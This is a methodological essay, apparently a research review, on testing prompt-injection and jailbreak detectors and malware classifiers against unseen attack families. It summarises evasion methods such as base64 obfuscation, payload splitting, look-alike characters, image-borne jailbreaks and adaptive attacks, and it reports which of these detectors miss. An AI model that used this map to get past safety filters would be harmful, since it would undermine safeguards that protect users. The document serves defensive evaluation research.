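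The training and test sets have no documents or inserted instructions in common. Training also leaves out three types of attack:

- obfuscation, which writes the instruction in base64, reversed text or another code
- payload splitting, which cuts the instruction into parts for the model to put back together
- attacks in languages other than English, with only eight test prompts.

Akhi trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model often used to classify text. When the test set was a random tenth of the training pool, accuracy was 100%. About 70% of those test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt, so shared templates may have contributed to that score. When Akhi withheld the three attack types from training, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that would come from labeling every prompt malicious.

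Some withheld attack types were harder to catch than others. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught 88.1% of the split attacks but only 18.2% of the obfuscated ones. It caught every attack of the types it was trained on.

Using more of the training data or a larger version of the model brought no consistent improvement. Akhi then added 24 examples of the withheld types to training, 15 obfuscated and 9 split. Accuracy on the remaining attacks of these two types and 418 harmless prompts combined rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.

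Shared templates could have explained this, since the obfuscated prompts combine only six opening phrases with five encodings. Akhi repeated the test with examples from only three phrases and two encodings, and restricted the split examples in a similar way. The test attacks used none of these. Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the detector caught every attack. Without the paper's later results, this would be good evidence that a few examples are enough to learn a new family.

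But the harmless test prompts contained no encoded or split text. Akhi wrote 200 more prompts with new encodings and new ways of splitting, half of them harmless. With the 24 examples, the detector caught 96.0% of encoded attacks, up from 23.3%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts it classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. For harmless split prompts, that share fell from 76.7% to 35.3%. The detector had learned to treat encoding and splitting as signs of an attack. It had no harmless encoded prompts to learn from, and a classifier this small probably can't decode base64.

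### Matched harmless controls

Akhi's first results could not have revealed this problem, however many prompts the test had. A detector that flags all encoded text and one that decodes the text and judges the request both catch every encoded attack. If none of the harmless test prompts is encoded, both can also have a false positive rate of zero. Distinguishing them requires harmless encoded prompts, so a test of a new attack form needs matched harmless controls.

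Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, use such controls to calculate a *harm gap* for chat models:

Δ = r_harmful − r_harmless

where r is the share of requests that the model refuses. For a detector, r can be the share of prompts it flags. The table applies this to Akhi's new encoded prompts. It also includes three detectors that anyone can download, two from the company Protect AI and one from the company deepset.

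| Detector | Encoded attacks flagged | Harmless encoded prompts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhi's, without the 24 examples | 23.3% | 8.0% | 15.3 points |
| Akhi's, with the 24 examples | 96.0% | 90.7% | 5.3 points |
| Protect AI v1 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 4.0 points |
| Protect AI v2 | 98.0% | 88.0% | 10.0 points |
| deepset | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The 24 examples made Akhi's detector flag four times as many encoded attacks, but it became no better at separating them from harmless encoded prompts. There are only 50 prompts of each kind, so differences of a few points may be chance. An operator whose users never send encoded text could still reasonably block all of it, but that isn't evidence that the detector recognises attacks.

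Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in chat models. They replaced letters with look-alike characters in 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and only 30% of the harmless ones. A benchmark that sent only harmful requests would rate Llama as slightly safer with look-alike characters, although Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

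The researchers also put the attack's template around unaltered text. This raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83% but made almost no difference on Qwen. Researchers should therefore test the template and the encoding separately. They should also test several encodings, since one can't represent them all. With mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

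Plain harmful requests also need controls. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had labelled at least 98.6% of the original test prompts correctly, but they labelled only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100% when GPT-4o phrased the same harmless questions differently, which shows that the probes had largely learned how harmful requests are usually worded.

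A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, which could have served as an early warning. If such a classifier does nearly as well as a probe, the probe's high score is little evidence that it detects intent.

For prompt injection, researchers can get controls by running the same software tools with and without an attack. The runs without an attack produce harmless outputs in exactly the format that the detector will see. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, did this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks. The detector Protect AI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

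A leave-one-family-out test should exclude the held-out family's controls from training as well as its attacks. If role-play attacks are held out but harmless role-plays remain in the training data, the detector has already been trained on the role-play format and may even have learned that role play is harmless.

### Attacks from earlier training

Protect AI v2 caught all 300 obfuscated attacks in the main test, while Akhi's classifier caught 18.2%. This doesn't establish that Protect AI v2 generalizes better to unseen attacks, because its training data may have included obfuscation. Akhi left obfuscation out of the training set for Akhi's own classifier but had no control over what Protect AI used.

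The page for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists, among other datasets, one of mixed injection techniques and a copy of XSTest, a common test for false positives on harmless prompts with alarming words. A good result on XSTest might therefore only show that the model saw those prompts in training. When a user, timesler, asked in *Details of training dataset(s)* what was in the training data, the company named public datasets and custom injections based on research and user feedback. It did not publish the custom injections, citing "a balance between transparency and confidentiality".

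Whether an attack is unseen depends on the training data as well as the attack. If the training data is unknown, a test can measure how many attacks the detector catches, which may be all a buyer needs, but it can't support a claim that the detector generalizes to a new family. This problem is common. Of the fifteen detectors Liu tested, only two had enough published information for an audit of their training data.

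Akhi's classifier, DeBERTa-v3, had already learned from large amounts of text before Akhi trained it, as had every language model whose activations a probe reads. That text may include published jailbreaks, so removing role play from the detector's own training set doesn't guarantee that the underlying model was never trained on it. *FUSE* points out that researchers can't measure this exposure within a study. Sometimes dates can rule out a particular source. Liu used Llama-3.1-8B to judge AgentDojo outputs because its training data ends six months before the benchmark's release. The model can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks, but its training data may include similar ones.

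Researchers can also write new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guard models, which screen prompts for harmful content, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. That may look like proof that it had trained on the public prompts, but the two sets differ in other ways:

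- About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that let everything through would lose more than 30 points without having memorised anything. This explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop, since its results imply that it caught about 90% of the public attacks and at most 36% of the new ones.
- The new prompts are subtler. Many present the request as business or research, for example as a supplier's question about access to a database.

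Young acknowledges that the drop doesn't prove contamination. Liu's audit made a fairer comparison possible, between seen and unseen attacks of the same form. PIGuard's published training data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the output of shopping tools, so seen and unseen attacks had the same surroundings. At a 1% false positive rate on these outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of the attacks that used a new one. The small difference means little because only nine instructions were new, but PIGuard showed no visible advantage on the instructions it had seen.

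Familiarity with the surrounding text seems to have mattered much more. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of BIPIA attacks whose instructions were not in its training data, but only 2.1% of AgentDojo attacks. Horizon-Labs, the other detector that Liu could audit, was trained on injections in documents and tool outputs. It caught 82.2% of AgentDojo attacks, although Liu found no AgentDojo attack templates in its sources. Liu searched only for exact copies and may have missed paraphrases. Even a complete search for copied attacks would not have revealed that the detector's training data resembled AgentDojo attacks in form.

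## Does splitting by time remove the need to define families?

Researchers can split the data by date, training a detector on everything that existed before a chosen date and testing it on everything that came later. This test is realistic because companies use detectors in much the same way. Nobody has to decide whether PAIR and TAP are one family or two, and a wrong antivirus label can't put a file on the wrong side of the split. However, researchers still need family labels to interpret the score.

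### The TESSERACT rules

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for testing Android malware detectors over time:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

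Without the second rule, all the malicious apps could be older than the harmless ones, and a detector could separate them just by checking which version of Android's system functions they call.

The third rule matters because Pendlebury and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector that flags every app has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of malware in the test. Its F1 is 0.95 if 90% of the test apps are malware and 0.18 if 10% are. An unrealistically high share of malware can therefore keep F1 high even when a detector gets worse. When both training and test sets contained 90% malware, splitting the apps by time lowered the F1 of two published detectors by only 0.01 and 0.04.

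To measure decline, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each month and take the area under the resulting curve:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ_k [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

where f(k) is the F1 in month k and N is the number of months. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 in three months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.75 and 0.55, and the AUT (area under time) is 0.65.

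### How much the scores fell

Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, trained detectors on the first year and tested them on the other two. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps and tested on those from 2015 to 2018. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as permissions and function calls, and DeepDrebin is a neural network with the same features. MaMaDroid classifies apps by which functions call which others. The table gives F1 when malware makes up 10% of both the training and test sets.

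| Study | Detector | Random split | Split by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

These drops are very large partly because a random split probably puts at least one member of every malware family in the training set, and one variant may be enough to recognise many others. A time split keeps families that had not yet appeared out of the training set, so it holds out some families without anyone having to name them.

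The time splits also had less training data, because they used one year of apps while the random splits drew on the whole period. The smaller training set is probably not the main cause of the decline, since *Temporal Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Malware Classification for Digital Forensics* found clear declines over time even in models trained on larger datasets. The paper suggests training on fewer but more recent files and retraining after a few months. The size of the decline also depends on the setting. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows and PDF malware than in Android apps.

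The best detector depends on the length of the test. Over 24 months, the neural network had the highest AUT, at 0.64 compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. But Drebin was ahead for the first few months, so a company that retrains often might prefer it. In the longer test by Kan and colleagues, which used only the 10,000 most important features, Drebin outperformed the neural network overall.

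Breaking the second rule can raise or lower a score. When the malicious and harmless apps came from different periods, MaMaDroid scored 0.65 instead of 0.32 in the first study, while Drebin scored 0.30 instead of 0.47 in the extended study.

### New families and changed ones

You can't tell from a falling score whether new families arrived or old ones changed. He, Lei and colleagues (2024) emphasise new families, which they say can push a classifier's accuracy close to random guessing. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies changes within families as the main source of drift. *FARM* (2026) tests the two separately.

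Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, looked for the cause in an extended version of the TESSERACT data, covering 2014 to 2018. They trained one detector on the first six months. For each later month, they trained a second detector on the same apps plus half of that month's apps, and tested both detectors on the other half. When the second detector did much better, they checked which families the first had missed.

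Two families accounted for most of the decline, and harmless apps contributed very little. Dnotua was absent from the first six months and became common only from month 31. Airpush was in the training data from the start, but its later apps had different features.

Chow and colleagues also trained detectors on one malware family at a time, using apps from its first six months in the data, and tested them on later apps from the five largest families. For each family, the table compares the detector trained on that family with the best of the other four.

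| Test family | Recall after training on its own early apps | Best recall after training on another family |
|---|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% | 7.1% (Kuguo) |
| Dnotua | 98.7% | 1.2% (Kuguo) |
| Dowgin | 84.0% | 61.2% (Kuguo) |
| Airpush | 51.4% | 19.0% (Kuguo) |
| Kuguo | 36.8% | 93.7% (Dowgin) |

Dnotua counts as new here, since no detector trained on another family caught more than 1.2% of it. Airpush was a known family, but the detector trained on it missed almost half of its later apps. Kuguo's later apps were much easier to catch after training on Dowgin than after training on early Kuguo.

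The analysis covers only five of 177 families, so smaller ones may have behaved differently. Still, it shows how much a time-split score can depend on a few events. If the training period had ended after month 36 instead of month 6, Dnotua would have been a known family and the decline would probably have been much smaller. A time split covers one stretch of history, and two years of monthly scores may include the arrival of only one or two important families. Chow and colleagues could discover this dependence only because they had family labels.

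### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, brought this kind of test to language models. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

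They then tried retraining it every week without any new human labels. The procedure is simple:

1. The current detector labels all of the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless.
2. The researchers add these prompts to the training data, treating the labels as correct.
3. They retrain the detector and use it for the following week.

At a 0.1% false positive rate, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the test period, and the detector retrained on its own labels caught 99.7%. Weekly retraining with human labels also gave 99.7%, so the detector's own labels were good enough for retraining. In the last month, the fixed detector caught 94.5%, while the retrained one still caught 99.7%.

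Self-labelling needs enough human labels to start with. When only the first week had human labels, the retrained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained.

The dataset behind these results is repetitive. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates posted on the website JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues had no records of how often people used each template, so they simulated usage from the site's votes. For each day they drew ten templates, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and added a different harmful request to each. Each template appears about 40 times on average, so even with weekly retraining, many test prompts used a template that the detector had already been trained on.

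The retrained detector did much worse on two attacks that were absent from the dataset, catching 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of GCG prompts. A high score on later prompts, such as its 99.7%, may therefore reveal little about how a detector handles a new family. GCG dates from 2023, the same year as the data, but the dataset includes only human-written jailbreaks, so no split by date could have tested the detector on GCG.

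Piet and colleagues expected self-labelling to fail on very different attacks, so they built a second system to find them. It takes a prompt that produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether the model answers those too. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 40% of AutoDAN prompts and 59% of GCG prompts. On the main dataset it caught only 81.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, partly because it ignores attempts that fail. It is probably most useful for finding new attacks that analysts can add to the detector's training data.

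### Most of next year's malware comes from known families

Malware data show a similar mix of old and new families. *PhantomCall* (2026) compares the families in a detector's 2024 training data with those in two sets of 1,000 malicious files from 2025. The detector flagged the files in these sets at two different thresholds.

| False positive rate at the threshold | Labelled families in 2025 | Also in the 2024 training data | Share of families already in training | Share of labelled files from those families |
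|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66 | 49 | 74.2% | 97.1% |
| 1% | 65 | 47 | 72.3% | 95.0% |

About a quarter of the families were new, but they supplied only 3% to 5% of the labelled files, or roughly 25 files in one set and 43 in the other. A detector could miss all of these files and still catch at least 95% of the labelled malware.

The true share of new families may be higher. The comparison leaves out the roughly 14% of files that had no family label. If all of those came from new families, known families would account for only 81% to 83% of the files. The researchers also kept only files that the detector already recognised as malicious, so any new family it missed completely was excluded. This selection suited the study's purpose, but it makes these figures a poor estimate of how much of all 2025 malware was new.

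The count also depends on how far back the training data go. In the Windows study by Li and colleagues, up to half of each month's lineages had not appeared the month before. Many of these may have been older families, and a full year of training data would contain more of them.

### When the date stands in for something else

Attacks from after the cutoff date may also share some other property that affects the result. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied jailbreaks of models that read both text and images. Many safety filters read only text, so an attacker can hide a harmful request in a picture. The researchers built a preprocessor that transcribes the picture and restates the request in plain English before the filter sees it.

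The preprocessor was built on 31 May 2026, when the test suite had seven attacks, and four more were added on 16 July. All four later attacks deliver the request through an image, while five of the first seven use text. Splitting by date may therefore not give a fair held-out set, even though nobody chose the later attacks to make the results look better or worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten combinations of a preprocessing filter and a model. For each, they checked whether the filter significantly reduced the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked.

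| Attacks in the test | Text | Image | Combinations with a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 5 | 6 | 0 of 10 |
| Seven from before the cut-off | 5 | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Four added after the cut-off | 0 | 4 | 8 of 10 |
| Two image attacks from before the cut-off | 0 | 2 | 8 of 10 |

The difference between the second and third rows came from the kind of attack and not its date, since the two older image attacks in the last row gave the same result as the four later ones. Without the last row, a reader could wrongly conclude that the preprocessor works better on new attacks than on those available when it was built. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the difference to the kind of attack, and their control is a good example of how to check for this problem.

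Even the distinction between image and text attacks may be too broad an explanation. CodeAttack, a text attack, succeeded more often with the preprocessor because restating the code in plain English removed clues that the filter could use. Without CodeAttack in the full suite, nine of the ten combinations improved significantly, although four text attacks remained.

No text attack was added after the cut-off, so the experiment can't show how the preprocessor handles later text attacks. The experiment also dates each attack by when the researchers added it, which may be long after its invention. At least two of the four later attacks came from papers published in 2025. These attacks were new to the test suite, but the preprocessor's developers could have known about them.

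A researcher who splits by time doesn't have to define families, but still has to decide what counts as an attack's first appearance. JailbreaksOverTime, for example, dates a template from JailbreakChat to the day its vote count peaked, even if people had been using it for weeks.

### What a good score on later attacks supports

A time split supports a claim about the near future's mix of old and new attacks, provided that the mix resembles the one in the test. For a company deciding whether to install a detector or how often to retrain it, this may be the most useful claim. It is much weaker evidence about new families, because they may make up only a small part of the mix:

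recall on later attacks = w × recall on known families + (1 − w) × recall on new families

where w is the share of later attacks that come from known families. Take two invented detectors and a w of 95%, as in the second 2025 malware set:

| Detector | Known families | New families | All later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 10% | 93.6% |
| B | 92% | 80% | 91.4% |

Detector A scores best on the time split, although it misses nine in ten attacks from new families. It may still be the right choice for a company that can retrain every week.

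The mix can also change in response to the detector. Attackers wrote the later attacks in these datasets without knowing about the detector under test, which Piet and colleagues state as an assumption. Once a company installs detector A, attackers have a reason to move to the families it misses, which lowers w and therefore the score.

To support a claim about new families, researchers would have to report the last term of the formula separately, which requires knowing which later attacks belong to families absent from training. They would also need more such attacks than the 25 or so in the first 2025 set.

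## Which split supports which claim?

A detector can catch 95% of the attacks in a random held-out tenth of its data, 95% of next year's attacks, or 95% of a family it never trained on, and each result supports a different claim. The table gives the strongest claim a good result under each split can justify and the main reason to doubt that claim.

| What the split keeps apart | Strongest justified claim: the defence handles... | Main remaining threat |
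|---|---|---|
| Random rows | New instances of the methods in training | Near-copies of test attacks in training |
| Templates | Known methods in new wording | The same harmful requests on both sides |
| Requests | Known techniques with new requests | The same templates on both sides |
| Methods | A new method in a known family | A very similar method in training |
| Families | The held-out families, without training on them | The held-out technique in training under another label |
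| Datasets | Data that other people collected | Another dataset with the same kind of attack |
| Categories | A broad kind of attack, without any examples of it | Too few categories to generalize from |
| Later dates | The near future's mix of old and new attacks | Known families that make up most of the test |
| Combinations of techniques | New mixtures of familiar techniques | One familiar technique that gives the attack away |

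The rows are not ordered from weak to strong. Training and test data can share the same requests after a split by family, and almost anything after a split by date. Researchers can combine designs to address this overlap. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that screen web traffic, holds out one family of web attacks at a time. In one of its datasets, it also assigns each payload (the hostile string inside a web request) to only one of the training, calibration and test sets.

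Many tests that papers describe as tests on new families belong in the methods row. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) holds out ten sources of jailbreaks, one at a time, including GCG, PAIR, ADC and a set of human-written jailbreaks. ADC searches with gradients, as GCG does, so holding out GCG alone can leave a closely related attack in the training data.

*When Benchmarks Lie* compares three of the designs. Holding out whole datasets gave the probe a lower AUC than holding out random rows, and holding out whole categories lowered it by another 2.8 points. Someone who expects more prompts from the same 18 collections can rely on the random-row AUC, but someone who expects prompts from a new source needs the AUC from one of the other two splits.

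The claim in the row for families is narrower than the one most papers make. A good result shows that the defence catches the families in the test. To generalise to other families, researchers have to treat the tested ones as a sample, which is usually very small.

### Counting families instead of prompts

Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 2,000 prompts, 500 from each of four held-out families, and it catches 90% of them. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points. But prompts from one family share a technique, so the detector tends to catch or miss them together. If role-play is one of the four families, another 500 role-play prompts would give a more precise figure for role-play but almost no information about a fifth family.

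Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They correct for it with the *design effect*, which converts the number of observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per family, and r is the correlation between the results for two prompts from the same family. If r is 0, the prompts are independent and n_eff equals n. If r is 1, the detector catches either all of a family or none of it, and n_eff is just the number of families. With r at 0.5, the 2,000 prompts are worth

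2,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.5) ≈ 8

independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.3 points to roughly 20. Doubling the number of prompts in each family would leave n_eff at about 8, because it can never exceed the number of families divided by r. Spreading the same 2,000 prompts over 40 families would raise it to 78.

A correlation of 0.5 may sound high, but real detectors come close. It can be estimated as

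r ≈ s² / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the mean detection rate and s² is the variance of the rates between families. Tehabsim and colleagues report rates for the MTK detector on twelve jailbreak families. On Llama-2 they range from 3.4% for Zulu prompts to 96.3% for jailbreaks collected from the internet. The mean is 57.0% and the variance is 0.095, so r is about 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.34 to 0.42 on the other three models.

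The margin of error on the 57.0% is about 3 points if the twelve families are fixed and only the prompts vary, but about 20 points if the families are themselves a sample. Even 20 points is probably too small, since three of the twelve families are versions of one persuasion technique. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated their own intervals by resampling, and they say these intervals do not measure generalization to unseen jailbreak strategies.

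Prompts are still the right unit to sample for a claim about a known attack family. If a company only wants to know how often its detector catches GCG suffixes, 500 varied GCG prompts are a good test.

### When a defence passes every family

AdvGuard caught at least 99.9% of attacks in each of its four held-out families. Because the results vary so little between families, we can't usefully estimate r, but we can still ask how many other families might defeat AdvGuard.

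Suppose that a share q of all families would defeat it. The chance that k randomly drawn families all happen to come from the rest is (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Held-out families, all passed | Upper limit on the share of families that defeat the defence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

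For AdvGuard the limit is 53%. Four passes are too few to rule out that it would lose to half of all extraction attack families, since a defence that did would still pass four random ones about 6% of the time. The limit does not depend on the number of prompts or on whether recall is 95% or 99.98%.

The researcher has to define a defeat before running the test, for example as recall below 80% at a 1% false positive rate. If one family out of twelve defeats the defence, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of families that would defeat it is 34%, compared with 22% if none do.

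Malware researchers could reach 59 families fairly easily, since Patel and colleagues had 184 lineages to choose from. Jailbreak researchers mostly can't reach that number, and the leave-one-out tests on language-model attacks in the earlier sections used four to ten methods or tools.

### Why the sample is rarely random

The calculation assumes that researchers draw the families independently and at random from all the families that the defence will face, which they almost never do.

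Researchers tend to test attacks that have a published description and working code. Luo and Han chose the most effective attacks in each of their groups, which makes the test harder in one respect than a random draw would. But effective published attacks are also the ones defence developers know best. *Escalate or Close* limits its main tests to families with at least 1,000 held-out test attacks and treats four others, including Log4Shell and Shellshock, as case studies. This is sensible because small families give noisy results, but it favours common attacks.

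Chance can also shape the sample. For one experiment, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* went through most of the held-out sources in alphabetical order and stopped at 50 complete runs, which left out TAP, the next source. Choosing sources alphabetically is probably harmless, but it isn't random sampling.

Related families are not independent tests. Passing both PAIR and TAP, for example, probably provides little more evidence than passing one. If twelve families amount to eight distinct kinds of attack, the limit rises from 22% to 31%.

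The population of attacks also changes. People who invent new jailbreaks will know about today's defences and try to get past them, so their attacks won't resemble a random sample of today's attacks.

Each round of a leave-one-family-out test trains a new copy of the detector, but the company usually deploys one trained on all the families. That final detector has never been tested on a held-out family. It probably does at least as well as the copies, although Fomin's results on injected emails show that training on related attacks can sometimes make detection worse.

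For these reasons, the limits in the table are best read as a rough guide to how little we can conclude from a few attack families. Knowing how a particular defence works may justify more confidence than the formula does. For example, AdvGuard will probably catch a fifth extraction tool if that tool also repeats its queries.

### Choosing settings without the held-out families

A family is no longer unseen if the researcher used it to choose the defence's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined this problem for image classifiers that train on several kinds of image, called domains, and face a new one in the test. A classifier might train on photographs and sketches, for example, and then have to label cartoons. They compare three ways to choose settings:

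- Hold back part of each training domain and choose the settings that do best on those parts. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings with the best average on the domain left out. This assumes that all domains come from one population, much like the assumption behind the 53% limit.
- Choose the settings that do best on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and they ask researchers who do it to say so.

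The choice can determine which method appears best. The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method designed to ignore such links.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back parts of the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
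| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A researcher who chose settings on the test domain would report that IRM is almost 12 points better than ordinary training, while one who used held-back training data would report no difference. This is the most extreme of the seven datasets. Averaged across all seven, choosing on the test domain gained only about 2 points, and none of the eight specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection rule. In the published version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen algorithms and again found none that beat ordinary training by more than one point.

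For attacks, the strictest approach puts one leave-one-family-out test inside another. With twelve families, the researcher

1. sets one family aside for the final test
2. leaves out each of the other eleven in turn, for every setting under consideration
3. chooses the setting with the best average and retrains on all eleven
4. tests once on the family set aside, then repeats the process for the next family.

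With 20 possible settings, this takes 2,640 training runs before the twelve final ones, which is feasible for a small probe but not for adversarial training of a large model. Setting aside a few families for choosing settings, and excluding them from the score, needs fewer runs. Held-back data from the training families may also be good enough. In the image experiments, it did better on average than leaving out whole domains, though mostly because of Colored MNIST. Ibrahim and colleagues used only accuracy against the training attacks to decide when to stop training.

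The rule is easy to break without intending or doing much harm. For three of the four main models in *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin chose which layer to read by its accuracy on the held-out datasets. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer and the position in the prompt. The scores on the other three may therefore be a little too high. If so, the real gap between scores on random rows and on unseen datasets is larger than reported, which strengthens the paper's main conclusion.

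### Thresholds and random seeds

Thresholds need the same care, because a small change can turn a failure into a success. Tehabsim and colleagues found that on Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts, and every SAA prompt at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. A researcher who looked at the SAA results before choosing the threshold could report a perfect score with about two more false alarms per hundred harmless prompts. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the false positive rate in advance and using only harmless prompts to set the threshold.

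The choice of random seed can have just as large an effect. With the seed in its public release, MTK caught all SAA prompts on Mistral, but its median detection rate over 50 seeds was 30.3%. The released seeds ranked first or second out of 50 by mean AUC on all four models. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results over several draws of the reference data.

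*Escalate or Close* excludes the held-out family from training, recalibration and the setting of every threshold. This is as strict as a test can be for a detector that the researchers train themselves. But excluding the family makes no difference for a pretrained model whose threshold is set by a fixed false positive rate. That threshold depends only on harmless requests, and recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, so the model makes the same decisions whichever family the researchers leave out.

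### Mean, minimum and worst case per input

Neither the mean nor the minimum over held-out families covers an attacker who tries every attack on each input. For that case, Ibrahim and colleagues measure

R = 1 − E[ max error(f(D(x)), y) ], with D ranging over the attacks

The error is 1 if the network f mislabels the attacked image and 0 if it doesn't. R is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every attack in the set.

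One network for classifying handwritten digits was trained on three attacks. Against five attacks or attack settings not used in training, its accuracy was 72.6%, 64.8%, 58.8%, 44.0% and 42.1%. The mean is 56.5% and the minimum is 42.1%, but the network classified only 25.9% of the images correctly under all five, because the attacks often fooled it on different images.

The other five figures don't determine the last one. Two attack families that each defeat a chat model's defence on 30% of requests together defeat it on 30% if they succeed on the same requests, and on 60% if they succeed on entirely different ones. To measure the combined rate, researchers have to apply every attack to the same inputs and record each result. Many jailbreak collections make that impossible because each family comes with its own list of requests.

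The score also depends on how often the attacker may try. Luo and Han count a request as jailbroken if any attempt with any variant of an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries. As a baseline, they sent plain harmful requests with no jailbreak at all:

| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 4% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 9% |
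| 80 | 98% | 67% | 9% |

On Vicuna, repeated attempts alone raised the success rate by 40 points. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the paper gives the number of attempts, and two attacks are comparable only if both had the same number.

Papers should also print the result for each family, since a summary can hide which defence works better against which family. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compares several defences under two kinds of attack, a genetic search and a search directed by a language model. A guard model let through 3% of the genetic attacks and 19% of the model-directed ones. A system prompt that primes the model to refuse let through 75% of the genetic attacks and 7% of the model-directed ones. Which of these two defences looks better therefore depends on which attack is tested. The genetic search tried far more candidates per request (a median of 720,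 compared with 24), so some of the difference comes from the number of candidates rather than the kind of attack.

### Attackers who adapt

No fixed split can support a claim about an attacker who adapts to the defence, because the test attacks in all nine designs stay the same whatever the defence is.

Adaptation also makes the limit for random families irrelevant. Suppose a defence passes 59 families and only 1% of all families would defeat it. An attacker who picks families at random would rarely hit on one of those, but an adaptive attacker will look for them. An attacker can also exploit rare failures within a family. A detector with 99% recall misses one attack prompt in a hundred. If the misses are independent, an attacker who keeps sending new prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

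*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

Held-out tests are worth running alongside adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks are the harder test, but they don't provide all the evidence that held-out tests do.

A defense that fails on a held-out family is also vulnerable to adaptive attackers, because they can use that family unchanged. MTK missed almost every SAA prompt on Llama-3, although nobody had designed SAA to evade it. Results on held-out attacks can therefore refute a claim of robustness but not establish one.

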